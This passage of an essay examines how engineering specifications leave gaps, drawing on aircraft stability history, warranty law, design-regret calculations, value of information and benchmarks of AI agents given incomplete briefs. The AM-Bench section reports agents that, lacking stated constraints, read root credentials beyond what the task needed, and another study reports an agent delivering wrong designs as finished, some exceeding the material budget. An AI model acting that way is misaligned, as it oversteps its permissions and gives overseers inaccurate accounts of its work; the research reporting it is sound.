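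At first, people did not agree on whether an airplane should be stable, meaning that it returns to steady flight after a gust without the pilot's help. Vincenti describes this disagreement in *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, published in Invention & Technology. Stability makes an airplane harder to manoeuvre, and several successful airplanes of the war lacked it. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, Frederick Norton and Eddie Allen of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's research agency, reported that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable airplane from an unstable one.

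By 1935, designers considered the need for stability obvious. Vincenti attributes this to changes in the pilot's job. Flights had become longer and more tiring, landings were faster, and pilots flew more often without seeing the ground. They also had to take their hands off the controls to operate the radio. He argues that engineers could not have found the right balance between stability and control by reasoning alone, because it depended on the needs and limits of human pilots.

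"Stable, but not too stable" still isn't a figure a designer can aim for. In the 1930s, Edward Warner wrote the first American list of requirements while advising the Douglas company on a large transport, the DC-4. NACA tested an airplane against the list and found that several items needed changing. Robert Gilruth then led a broader programme of flight tests, in which instruments recorded control forces and the airplane's motion while a test pilot flew set manoeuvres. His *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* drew on complete tests of 16 airplanes and compared the measurements with pilots' opinions of each one.

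One of Gilruth's most useful measures was the force per g, which is how much harder the pilot has to pull on the stick for each additional g of acceleration in a turn. He set a limit of 6 pounds per g for fighters and other light types, because fighter pilots found anything above that heavy. Transports and heavy bombers, which don't manoeuvre constantly, could have up to 50 pounds per g.

The stick must not be too light either, or a pilot might break the airplane by accident. Gilruth therefore required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest acceleration that the structure may bear. A fighter with a limit of 9 g starts from 1 g in level flight, so its stick force must be at least 30 / (9 − 1), or about 4 pounds per g, and no more than 6. For a transport with a limit of 3 g, the minimum is 15 pounds per g and the maximum is 50.

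A designer can reach these figures by changing the tail, the balance of the elevator or the centre of gravity, without consulting a pilot. Yet the requirements contain a good deal about pilots. For example, when the pilot changes the engine power or the flaps, the force needed to hold the speed may not exceed about 80 percent of what a person can apply with one hand. Gilruth explains that the pilot needs the other hand for the throttles, the flaps or the trim. A program could meet the force limit without any information about hands.

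Designers could not have worked out from theory which quantities to measure. By 1911 the mathematician G. H. Bryan had published a rigorous analysis of airplane motion, which included a slow oscillation in which the airplane gains and loses speed over many seconds. Flight tests later showed that the rate at which this oscillation dies away does not affect how well pilots can fly the airplane, so Gilruth set no requirement for it. He did set one for a much quicker oscillation, which makes flying in rough air unpleasant and can be dangerous in a dive.

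Vincenti identified at least seven elements in this history, which the blog post *Epistemology In Engineering Learning* (2013) lists. Engineers had to get to know the airplane and recognise the problem, find the basic variables, and develop instruments and flying techniques to measure them. Meanwhile, pilots had to form firm opinions about what they liked. Somebody then had to combine these partial results into a research plan, measure a range of airplanes, and compare the measurements with the opinions. In his article on stability, Vincenti says that designers, aerodynamicists, pilots and instrument specialists produced this knowledge together. Much of the 25 years seems to have gone into finding out what to measure, since Gilruth's own tests took only a few years.

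Even then, a designer couldn't use the specifications without knowing whether the airplane was a fighter or a transport. As with the tolerance class, the designer needs a fact about the use that the rule doesn't contain. But the client can supply that fact in a single word, and the specifications give the designer the benefit of a quarter century of flying experience. This example supports the middle view better than any other in this section.

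### Who answers for the missing fact

When no standard fills a gap in a specification, buyers and sellers rely on shared expectations. American courts have rules for deciding who bears the loss when those expectations fail. For goods, most of these rules come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted.

Under section 2-314, goods from a merchant who regularly deals in them must be fit for their ordinary purposes, so a customer who buys a garden bracket doesn't have to mention that it will be exposed to rain. Under section 2-315, the goods must also suit the buyer's particular purpose, but only if the seller has reason to know that purpose and to know that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose suitable goods. The code's official commentary gives the example of shoes, which people ordinarily use for walking on normal ground,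 but a seller may know that one customer wants a pair for climbing mountains.

A customer who tells a shop they need a bracket to hold a camera on a sea wall, and asks it to recommend one, can probably rely on section 2-315 if the bracket corrodes within a year. A customer who takes the same bracket off the shelf without saying what it is for can't. A customer who has a workshop make the bracket from a complete drawing normally can't either, because they relied on the drawing rather than the workshop's judgment. Sellers can also disclaim both warranties, within limits.

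For construction, the leading case is United States v. Spearin, which the Supreme Court decided in 1918. George Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard from the government's plans. A sewer crossed the site, and the plans gave the dimensions, material and position of a replacement section, which Spearin built as drawn. About a year later, heavy rain fell at high tide, the new section burst, and water flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer had forced most of the water into Spearin's section. Neither the city's plans nor the government's showed the dam, and the officials in charge had not known about it.

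The Court held that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. The contract required Spearin to inspect the site and check the plans, but the Court ruled that this did not oblige him to judge "their adequacy to accomplish the purpose in view". In Zave and Jackson's terms, Spearin had to meet the specification S, and the government was responsible for a fact missing from the domain knowledge K.

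These rules fit the middle view fairly well. A seller has to know how a product is ordinarily used, which custom and standards can show, and the buyer has to disclose anything unusual. A contractor with complete plans needs to know even less, although courts expect contractors to ask about obvious errors. A narrow engineering AI, however, would be more like a contractor who is given only a required result, such as "holds 20 kg". Courts generally don't extend Spearin's protection to such contractors, because the contractors choose the means.

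The law also deals mostly with who pays. Spearin recovered his money, but the dock had still flooded. Compensation and repair are usually good enough for brackets and sewers, but they would be little help after a failed pivotal act.

### Rules for things that have no past

The main objection to the middle view is that rules can cover only what people have already learned. Engineers know how brackets fail because they have centuries of experience with them. A decisive technology of the kind MIRI hoped for would be new, so the solver might lack the rules it needs when the stakes are highest.

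The designer of an unprecedented machine can still rely on existing standards for many small decisions. Conway's rules worked for chips that nobody had imagined in 1977, because the factory's errors don't depend on what a chip computes. Most new machines also contain old parts, such as the screws in a fusion reactor, and the standards for those parts still apply.

Rules fail when something their authors took for granted changes. Lyon expected designs based on λ to last only until the manufacturing process changed radically. The rule that airplanes must be stable lasted for decades, until engineers began to build deliberately unstable fighters that respond faster. Automatic controls now make the constant small corrections that used to exhaust pilots. A more expensive example is Ariane 5, which reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket along with assumptions about the flight that were no longer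 true.

A solver that works from rules must therefore be able to tell when a rule does not apply. This is easy if the rule includes its limits. The 1989 tolerances covered parts machined from metal or formed from sheet metal, and a program can check whether a part qualifies. But the engineers who called stability obvious in 1935 didn't add "as long as a human makes the corrections", because they had no reason to imagine anything else. Recognizing that automatic controls had removed the need for the rule required knowing why it existed, and the reason was a fact about pilots. A standard could also record its reasons, but a solver would need some of the understanding that the rule was supposed to replace in order to use them.

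For Yudkowsky's example of nanosystems that melt GPUs, some stored knowledge would carry over, such as the strengths of chemical bonds and the melting point of silicon. But no workshops build such machines, so there is no customary accuracy to measure, and nobody has experience of how the machines ought to behave among hospitals and data centres. People could try to gather this knowledge as Gilruth did, with prototypes, instruments and observers, and simulation might make the work much faster than it was for airplanes. Gilruth, however, had 16 airplanes that already flew and pilots who had spent years forming opinions about similar ones. The builders of the first such machine would have to start by finding out which quantities matter.

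Another difficulty is that adversaries can read the standards too. If a standard for theft-resistant brackets names the type of screw, a thief can learn from it which screwdriver to bring. A committee can revise the standard after each new kind of theft. This works tolerably well while losses are small and later brackets can be improved, but it would not work for a machine that has to succeed on its first use.

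## How to tell whether a gap changes the right design

A solver with no standard to follow may still not need to find out how people will use the artifact, because some gaps don't affect what it should build. If the client forgets to say whether the bracket's load will sit 5 or 30 cm from the wall, a screw and plug that hold 1,000 newtons will do at either distance. Claim 2, that filling gaps well depends on facts about use, therefore holds for only some gaps. Decision theory offers a way to tell which gaps those are, and two engineers recently applied it to incomplete problems from the research literature.

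### Readings and design regret

The test starts with a list of readings, each of which fills all the gaps in one way. For each reading, the designer works out the best design, as if the client had asked for exactly what that reading says. The designer can then score any other design by its design regret under a reading, which is how much worse it performs than the best design for that reading.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-Guided Clarification*, turn this into a calculation for topology optimization, the kind of problem they also set for AI agents. They measure a part by its compliance, which is roughly how much it gives under its load, so lower is better. If C(d, t) is the compliance of design d under reading t, and V(t) is the lowest compliance that any known design achieves under t, then

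regret(d, t) = C(d, t) / V(t) − 1

A regret of 0.05 means that the part is 5 percent more flexible than necessary. The gaps are harmless if at least one design keeps its regret within a chosen tolerance under every reading on the list, because the solver can build that design without learning which reading is true. Otherwise, any design the solver builds will exceed the tolerance under at least one reading, and someone has to rule that reading out or accept the risk.

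Researchers in robotics use a similar rule to decide when a robot can stop gathering information and act. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot hand that has to push a button it can locate only by touch. The robot can stop searching as soon as a single push would work for every position that its touches have not ruled out, even if the button's exact position is still uncertain.

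Whether a gap changes the right design depends on what the designer measures. Reversing a single load leaves the stiffest design unchanged, so a missing plus or minus sign doesn't matter when the measure is stiffness. Yang and Wang still always ask about the sign, because anyone who later calculates stresses or movements will need it. Cast iron, for example, withstands compression far better than tension, so the direction of the load could determine whether a cast-iron bracket cracks. Someone therefore has to know enough about how the artifact will be used to choose the right measure before testing whether the gap matters.

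Regret is also relative to the best possible design, so a design with low regret may not be good enough. If even the best possible bracket sags too much for the client, one within 5 percent of it will too.

### Two springs

Yang and Wang show why the test has to compare designs, using two springs that share one unit of material. The first spring gets a share x and the second gets the rest, and each spring's stiffness is the cube of its share. The client has left out a number θ, between 0 and 1, that sets the forces: θ² on the first spring and (1 − θ)² on the second. A spring's compliance is its force squared divided by its stiffness, so the total is

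C = θ⁴ / x³ + (1 − θ)⁴ / (1 − x)³

The best design sets x equal to θ. The two terms then reduce to θ and 1 − θ, which add up to a compliance of exactly 1 under every reading. Comparing only the best results would therefore not show that the best design depends on θ.

But suppose the solver assumes that θ is 0.5 and splits the material evenly. If θ is really 0.2, the compliance is (0.0016 + 0.4096) / 0.125, or 3.2896. This is 229 percent higher than with the best design for that reading, because the second spring carries 16 times the force of the first but has only half the material.

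The formula also shows that an even split's regret stays within 5 percent as long as θ lies between about 0.455 and 0.545, so a client who can guarantee that range need not specify θ more precisely. If θ might be either 0.2 or 0.8, the even split is still the best compromise, but it is 229 percent worse than the best split for either value.

A client with material to spare can avoid this problem by overbuilding. An even split of 1.47 units uses 47 percent more material and comes within 5 percent of the best one-unit design at both values of θ.

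### Thirty-six incomplete problems

To find out how often gaps matter, Yang and Wang retrieved 247 papers that mention topology optimization from the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 and looked at the main worked example in each. They could have rebuilt 132 of the examples with their software, but 57 of those left something unspecified in both the text and the figures. A paper might mark a load with an arrow without giving its exact position on the edge, or draw a support without giving its length. Spot checks of 31 screening records led to corrections in 10, so these counts are estimates.

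They dropped the examples that they couldn't turn into a short list of readings and those that they resolved by looking more closely. This left 36 problems with 134 readings in total. They computed a best design for each reading and scored it under the other readings of the same problem, with the tolerance set at 5 percent.

Yang and Wang first had the solver ask nothing. It assumed the default reading, usually the one that the paper seemed to show, and built the best design for it. In 26 of the 36 problems, this design failed at least one other reading by exceeding the tolerance or breaking a fixed condition, such as a region that has to stay solid. When they took each of the 134 readings in turn as the true one, the default design failed 65 times.

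Few of these failures were narrow. In the two-dimensional problems, every default design had a worst regret either below 5 percent, where the gap hardly mattered, or above 1,000 percent, where it ruined the design.

The solver was then allowed to ask questions, which a simulated client always answered correctly. Under every rule except the first, the solver also asked about any missing load direction, load sign or material budget. The table omits those questions.

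| Rule for the solver | Questions over 134 cases | Designs that failed a reading still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Build the default design | 0 | 101 |
| Ask about every gap | 188 | 0 |
| Ask about certain types of gap, without calculating | 143 | 15 |
| Ask only while the default design fails some remaining reading | 117 | 0 |
| Ask only while every computed design fails some remaining reading | 105 | 0 |
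| Try a compromise design first, then follow the rule above | 75 | 0 |

The fifth row is Yang and Wang's full method, which saved 83 of the 188 questions. Checking the default design saved 71 of those. Choosing which question to ask first saved none, since most of the problems had at most one gap left to ask about. The full method required 136 questions at a tolerance of 1 percent and 92 at 20 percent, so even a client who accepted the looser tolerance would still have had to answer about half of the 188.

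The third row bears most directly on claim 2. A solver that judged gaps by their type asked more questions than one that calculated whether each gap changed the right design, and it still delivered 15 bad designs. Once someone has listed the possible readings of the specification, a program can use mechanics to calculate whether a gap matters, without any information about people.

These results have some weaknesses. The zero for the full method follows from its stopping rule, and Yang and Wang developed their rules on the same 36 problems they report. Their best designs are only the best they found, and better ones found later raised the regret in three accepted cases to about 5.04 percent, just over the limit. Recomputing 30 of the problems on a finer grid changed the decisions in three, and in one of these the smallest worst-case regret any design could achieve rose from 1.1 to 13.3 percent.

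Calculating instead of asking also takes time. A less computationally demanding version of the method asked the same 105 questions, but avoiding each additional question still took about three minutes of extra computing in two dimensions and 39 minutes in three. Yang and Wang conclude that asking about everything is better when answers are easy to get and immediate.

### Why the position of a load mattered more than its width

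In separate experiments, Yang and Wang varied one fact at a time on four standard shapes: an arm fixed at one end, a beam, an L-shaped part and a plate with a hole. Each had a thin solid strip along the edge that carries the load.

The width of the loaded patch hardly mattered on three of the shapes, where a design made for one width was never more than about 0.54 percent worse at another. The beam was more sensitive. Its designs were up to 12.4 percent worse at other widths, although the one made for the default width stayed within 2.1 percent. The load's position could matter much more. In the worst case, a beam designed for a load in one place was about 2,200 times as flexible as it should have been when the load acted somewhere else.

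The likely reason is that the program puts material only where it helps carry the stated load. If the load gets wider but keeps its centre, most of the force still enters the same struts, whereas a load that moves may end up over empty space. Yang and Wang found that in many of the two-dimensional failures among the 36 problems, most of a load rested on empty space.

They then tested the effect of the solid strip. They took an arm designed for a load at mid-height, with material filling 40 percent of the space, and moved the load down:

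| Arm designed for a load at mid-height | Regret with the load at 35% of the height | Regret with the load at 20% of the height |
|---|---|---|
| No strip | 2,075 | 17,243 |
| Solid strip, two grid cells thick | 0.042 | 0.143 |

The strip carries the force sideways to the nearest struts. It cut the regret from 2,075 percent to 4.2 percent for the smaller move, which is within the tolerance, and to 14.3 percent for the larger move, which exceeds it.

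Yang and Wang warn that the largest regret figures are not physical percentages. Their program gives empty space a millionth of the stiffness of solid material, and the regret for a load that rests on empty space depends on that artificial number. A regret of 17,243 means that the part can't carry the load there at all.

Many engineers would add such a strip from habit, for instance as a mounting pad, without learning which question it let them skip. But adding a solid region around every possible loading point fixed the default design in only three of the 36 problems. Even when Yang and Wang also removed the readings that put a load or support on a single point, the default failed in 20.

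### Four responses to a gap

A solver that finds a harmful gap can assume a default, design for the worst reading, ask the client, or infer which reading is likely. We can compare these options using the bracket, whose 30 cm arm means the screw has to resist about 590 newtons. The plug holds 1,000 newtons in brick but only 200 in plasterboard. Suppose the client hasn't said what the wall is made of, and nine customers in ten have brick.

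The figures in this example are invented. A plain plug and screw cost $1. A wide rail that spreads the pull over six fixings costs $10 and holds on either wall. A falling bracket does $80 of damage.

| Response | Cost on brick | Cost on plasterboard | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume brick | $1 | $81 | $9.00 |
| Design for the worst reading | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| Ask, if asking is free | $1 | $10 | $1.90 |
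| Infer from the type of building | $2.80 on average | $24.20 on average | $4.94 |

**Assuming a default** is the cheaper of the two responses that use no further information, but only because brick is so common. If one customer in eight had plasterboard, the default would cost $11 on average and the rail would be the better choice.

A wrong assumption can also be hard to notice afterwards. In one setup of Yang and Wang's test of AI agents, the agent had to assume any missing fact, and it delivered six wrong problems as finished, five of them because it had guessed. One of the six made the part about 164 percent more flexible under the intended load, and another left that load practically unsupported. Three others looked slightly better than the correct design because they used 3 to 10 percent more material than the brief allowed. When Yang and Wang planted 226 faults that changed the intended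 problem, their automatic rule checks caught only 21.

Engineers call designing for the worst reading of a specification **robust design**, and it sometimes requires very little sacrifice. In *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997) computed the stiffest truss, a frame of straight bars, for a single load. With its compliance under that load scaled to 1.00, its compliance exceeded 8.4 under a different load only 0.5 percent as large, applied at a badly chosen joint. Compliance grows with the square of the load, so one would expect a figure nearer 0.000025. The optimization had removed every bar that wasn't needed to carry the stated load, including the ones that kept the frame steady.

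They then redesigned the truss to resist small forces, up to a tenth of the main load, at any of its free joints. This made it only 0.24 percent more flexible under the main load, and none of these small forces could raise its compliance more than 3 percent above the original optimum. Some towers that had to carry several loads at different times lost much more stiffness. Protecting them against stray forces up to 30 percent as large as the main ones made them 9, 29 and 56 percent more flexible under their intended loads.

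There may also be no robust design. Yang and Wang could try a single compromise in 98 cases, and it covered every reading in 64 of them. Their search might have missed better compromises in the other 34.

Designing for the worst case needs no probabilities. The rail costs at most $9 more than the best choice for the wall, while the plain plug can cost $71 more. A designer who doubts that nine walls in ten are brick may reasonably prefer the rail even though its expected cost is higher.

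If the solver asks, the client looks at the wall and answers, and the solver buys the right fixing. Asking has by far the lowest expected cost in the table, provided the client can be reached, knows the answer and doesn't mind the question.

**Inferring the likely reading.** Suppose the solver can't ask but knows whether the bracket is going into a new apartment, and that 80 percent of customers with plasterboard live in new apartments, compared with 20 percent of those with brick. Among customers in new apartments, the chance of plasterboard is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent, so the rail is worth buying. For everyone else it is under 3 percent, so the plain plug will do. The average cost drops from $9.00 to $4.94, although the bracket still falls for 2 percent of all customers.

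Inference requires more knowledge of the world than the other three. The solver has to know how people's homes differ and what it can infer about a wall from an address. A narrow system doesn't need this knowledge if it asks the client or fits a rail every time. Developers who want to avoid asking clients questions therefore have a reason to give a solver the kind of knowledge the plan for narrow AI leaves out.

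### What the context is worth

The table also gives the value of knowing the context, which is the expected loss of the best choice made without knowing it, minus the expected loss when the designer learns it first. *Value of Information* (2017) credits this definition to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. For the wall, the value is $9.00 − $1.90 = $7.10. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* explains that this is also the most worth spending on any survey to find out. The designer should therefore message the client rather than send a surveyor. The clue about the apartment is worth $9.00 − $4.94 = $4.06.

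The value of knowing the wall depends heavily on which fixings are available and what they cost. If the rail cost $1.50 instead of $10, the solver would fit it everywhere, and knowing the wall would be worth only 45 cents. Higher stakes make little difference as long as the rail exists. If a falling bracket did a million dollars of damage, the solver would always fit the $10 rail, and knowing the wall would save $8.10 on average. But if no fixing held on both walls, knowing the wall would be worth about $100,000. Facts about use are most valuable when failure is expensive and no affordable design works under every reading of the specification.

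An engineer can be very unsure of a fact and still have no reason to look it up. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, work through a choice between three protection systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros, with the dearer ones stronger on average. Adding the damage they expect from overloads brings the totals to 18.31, 15.84 and 17.12 million, so the middle system is the best choice. They then calculated what it would be worth to learn each uncertain quantity exactly:

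| Uncertain quantity | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|
| Strength of the cheapest system | €459,000 |
| Typical size of the peak load | €336,000 |
| Strength of the middle system | €81,000 |
| Cost of each unit of overload | €2,000 |
| Strength of the dearest system | €0 |

The most valuable fact to learn is the strength of the cheapest system, which the engineer would otherwise reject. If that system turned out to be strong enough, choosing it would save two million euros. The strength of the most expensive system is just as uncertain, but learning it would never change the choice. Learning the cost of an overload would almost never change the choice either, even though the standard deviation of that cost is a third of its average.

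Knowing all five quantities would be worth about €920,000, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Straub and colleagues note that facts can be worth more together than separately, so a solver that tests gaps one at a time may dismiss two that matter together. For example, frost and water inside the bracket's hollow arm may each do little harm alone, but together they can split the arm.

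### The reading nobody listed

All of these calculations start from a list of possibilities that somebody else wrote. The bracket's list had two walls. If the client's wall is crumbling old plaster over thin wooden strips, neither column of the table applies, and a designer can't tell from the arithmetic that a column is missing.

Yang and Wang found that a design can pass under every listed reading and fail severely just outside the list. One of their compromise designs works for a load at any of five positions on an edge, but a load at a position they left out can still make it fail. When they checked midpoints between listed readings, they found no case over the tolerance, but they didn't check every value in between.

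Even experts disagree about what belongs on the list. AI agents running Claude drafted the first version for Yang and Wang, who then reviewed it independently. Apart from the facts they always ask about, it contained 69 possible gaps. One reviewer kept all 69 open, while the other decided that the papers had in effect settled 25. The main results use the shorter list. Using a longer list, which kept every value that either reviewer accepted, increased the number of questions from 188 to 531 when asking about everything, and from 105 to 336 with the full method. Both reviewers work in the same engineering department and judged the same papers, though one judged nine of the problems from summary sheets.

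Their lists also cover only a few kinds of gap, such as the position of a load, the extent of a support and the shape of the space. A program could propose most of these from the entries its format requires, but it would leave out plasterboard, just as Drexler's specification generator would leave out rain. Whoever adds plasterboard to the list has to know that people hang brackets on it.

That knowledge can be quite shallow. The person needs to know that such walls exist and how much they hold, but not why builders like them. A handbook or an old complaint file could supply both facts. Once the reading is on the list, the solver needs only the figure of 200 newtons.

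Sometimes a designer can guard against a whole class of problems instead of listing them. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski wanted to do this because the usual method relies on the engineer's ability to "guess right" which loads will occur. Their truss resists any sufficiently small force at its joints, whatever exerts it. An overbuilt bracket works the same way. But someone still has to choose how much force to allow for and decide that force is the problem to guard against, since extra strength won't keep the screw from rusting.

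Yang and Wang fix the list of readings first and then score designs against it. This is reasonable for loads and supports, which stay the same whatever the solver draws. Adversaries are harder to list in advance because a thief responds to the finished bracket, and each new design may require additions to the list.

A one-page list of common tools and how long a thief is willing to stay might be enough for the camera bracket. If a machine has to keep working while its opponents respond, the list would have to include what chip owners, companies and governments might do about each version of the machine. The solver could still score the designs by calculation alone, but whoever kept the list up to date would need much of a strategic world model.

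## Whether people can supply the missing context when asked

Someone has to know that the bracket will hang in a garden or that thieves will want the camera, but it need not be the solver. The solver could produce several designs and let the client choose, or ask questions as it works. If people can supply the missing facts in these ways, claim 3 is false, because the solver doesn't have to work them out itself. A narrow system could then rely on its users for them.

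### Choosing among finished designs

Offering a choice works best for tradeoffs. A client who can't say what a kilogram is worth can often still pick the bracket they prefer. The solver can first remove any design that is dominated by another. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition, in which one design dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. As long as the criteria cover everything the client cares about, the client loses nothing by looking only at designs that no alternative dominates.

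There may be a great many undominated designs, though. Suppose the solver has 1,000 random designs, sorted from cheapest to most expensive, with no ties and with independent scores on each criterion. If price and weight are the only criteria, the tenth design is undominated only if it is lighter than all nine cheaper ones. Any of the ten is equally likely to be the lightest, so the chance is 1/10. Adding these chances for all 1,000 designs gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7 undominated designs.

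The same argument works for more criteria. The design in place k survives if none of the cheaper ones dominates it on the remaining criteria. If E(n, d) is the expected number of undominated designs among n designs on d criteria, then

E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n

with E(n, 1) = 1, because only one design can be the cheapest. This gives 29 undominated designs on three criteria, 157 on five and about 765 on ten.

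The number of designs that remain grows with the number of criteria because a design is discarded only if some rival matches or beats it on every criterion, and each new criterion is another on which it might beat that rival. With 20 criteria, the chance that one given design beats another on all of them is about one in a million. A thousand designs allow 999,000 such comparisons, so the solver can expect to discard about one design. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved that, as the number of designs n grows, the threshold is at 2 log n / log 2 criteria, which is 19.9 for 1,000 designs. Well beyond that threshold, almost certainly no design can be discarded.

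Real criteria are seldom independent. Steel is cheap and heavy, aluminium is light and dear, and hotels near the beach cost more. The hotels are the usual example in research on databases, where Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013), in *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions*, modelled this kind of conflict by removing the random points that were too good on all criteria together. Their formula gives a minimum for the expected number of undominated designs:

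| Criteria | Undominated among 1,000, independent criteria | Undominated among 1,000, conflicting criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | at least 55 |
| 3 | 29 | at least 242 |
| 5 | 157 | at least 717 |

In the extreme case, where every gain on one criterion costs exactly as much on the others, all 1,000 are undominated.

Criteria that agree leave fewer designs to choose from. Using less metal makes a bracket both lighter and cheaper to ship, so the best designs on one criterion are often the best on the other. Verel and colleagues scored all 262,144 possible solutions to an artificial problem on five criteria. They counted a solution as undominated if no other was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. About 26,000 solutions (one in ten) were undominated when the criteria conflicted mildly, compared with two or three (about one in 100,000) when the criteria agreed almost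 perfectly.

A client could shorten a long list of designs by putting a price on each criterion, such as five dollars per kilogram saved, but this can remove a design the client would have liked. Suppose one bracket costs $2 and weighs 1,000 grams, another costs $10 and weighs 200 grams, and a third costs $7 and weighs 700 grams. No bracket is both cheaper and lighter than another. Whatever price the client puts on weight, at least one of the first two beats the third. But a client with limits of $8 and 800 grams could use only the third.

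A missing criterion does more damage. A zinc coating makes a bracket more expensive and slightly heavier, so the bare steel version is better on both price and weight. A solver that measures only those two criteria will discard the coated bracket, which would last in the garden, before the client sees it. The client might look at a drawing of bare steel and remember to mention the rain, as Simon's architect remembered things while drawing the house. But a client who has never thought about rust will choose from the remaining brackets without realizing that they all rust.

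### Gaps that stop the work and gaps that don't

A solver can avoid this problem by asking about the weather, but only if it notices that the weather is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents do when a brief leaves things out. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder or summarising access logs, and wrote a complete brief for each, then six worse versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. By "context" they mean the files, sources and tools for the job, which is much narrower than the context of use. Constraints are rules about what the agent may open or change.

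Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, a harness being the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads. That made 20,160 runs. Huang and colleagues checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to all the rules in the complete brief, including any that it had not seen. The table gives percentages of runs:

| Brief | Finished | Kept the rules | Did both | Asked a question | Would do both with answers (estimate) |
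|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

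On average, unclear or missing goals cut the share of finished tasks by 57.2 points. Unclear or missing constraints cut it by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with the rules by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, every agent that finished broke a rule. In one task, an agent had to create a storage area on a server. With the complete brief, it finished all three runs and followed the rules. Without the constraints, it also finished all three, but each time it read the account profile and the root credentials, which give full control of the system.

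Nobody answered the agents' questions, so some runs were unfinished because the agent was sensibly waiting for a reply. To estimate the effect of answering, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete brief. The estimated gains were mostly in unfinished work. For the two kinds of constraint gap together, compliance would have risen by only 4.5 points, to 30.1 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that one question would recover everything the brief left out.

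Answers to the agents' questions would have been useful. A complete brief would have prevented failure in about 65 percent of the runs in which an agent asked about a task with missing constraints. But these runs accounted for only about 4 percent of all the failures that a complete brief would have prevented.

The likely explanation is that an agent can't do much without a goal but can finish the job without learning that a file was off limits. The bracket has both kinds of gap. A solver needs the load's distance from the wall to calculate the pull on the screw, but can finish the drawing without knowing about the rain.

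This is awkward for both sides of the argument about claim 3. The agents did badly when nobody told them the rules, which suggests that a solver can't count on asking. But they were general language models that had presumably read a great deal about passwords and permissions, so broad knowledge did not make them ask either. Agents in one harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete briefs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. Developers can therefore make an agent ask more by changing the harness, without teaching it anything about the world, although Huang and colleagues did not test whether a harness could make it ask about the right things.

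### When somebody answers

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents someone to ask. They removed details from the briefs of tasks in three existing benchmarks, which produced 285 incomplete versions, and added a simulated user, a language model that had the original brief and answered questions about the missing parts. On the benchmark MCP-Atlas, where agents use a variety of online tools, these are the percentages of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts:

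| Model | Complete brief | Incomplete brief | Incomplete brief, with a user to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Most of the models recovered more than half of the loss by asking, but none got back to its original score. On tasks set in a simulated software company, the gains were only 4 to 7 points. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts and improved from 69 to 91 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and did not improve on its 79 percent.

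In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues also removed constraints, with a much better result than in AM-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.7 percent of those tasks without a user and 77.5 percent with one. But the two studies mean different things by "constraint". In *LHAW*, it is typically a threshold or a limit, such as what counts as a "top" customer, and an agent that has to list the top customers can see that it needs to know this. In AM-Bench, the constraints are permissions, and nothing in the job itself shows the agent that it needs to know them.

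A vague detail can be worse than a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to guess confidently, while deleting the detail could make them notice the gap. Similarly, agents in AM-Bench asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. A client who writes that the bracket is for "a normal wall" may therefore get a worse result than one who doesn't mention the wall.

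Questions also take up people's time. Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when they told it that its user was waiting to help, but only 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive. The benefit from asking also fell by about a third. Yang and Wang cut the number of questions from 188 to 105 by first calculating which gaps mattered.

The user must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions about software faults that users could probably answer and ones they couldn't. The answerable questions tended to concern things people can observe, such as which web address appears in an error message. A question about which internal logic failed may be more relevant, but the person reporting the fault rarely knows the answer.

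The client for the bracket is in the same position. Few people know how hard they can pull on a screw in their wall before it comes out, but nearly anyone can knock on the wall and say whether it sounds hollow. To ask about the sound, the solver has to know that plasterboard sounds hollow and brick doesn't. So even a solver that knows exactly which figure it lacks may need some knowledge of people's homes to obtain it.

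### From office work to brackets

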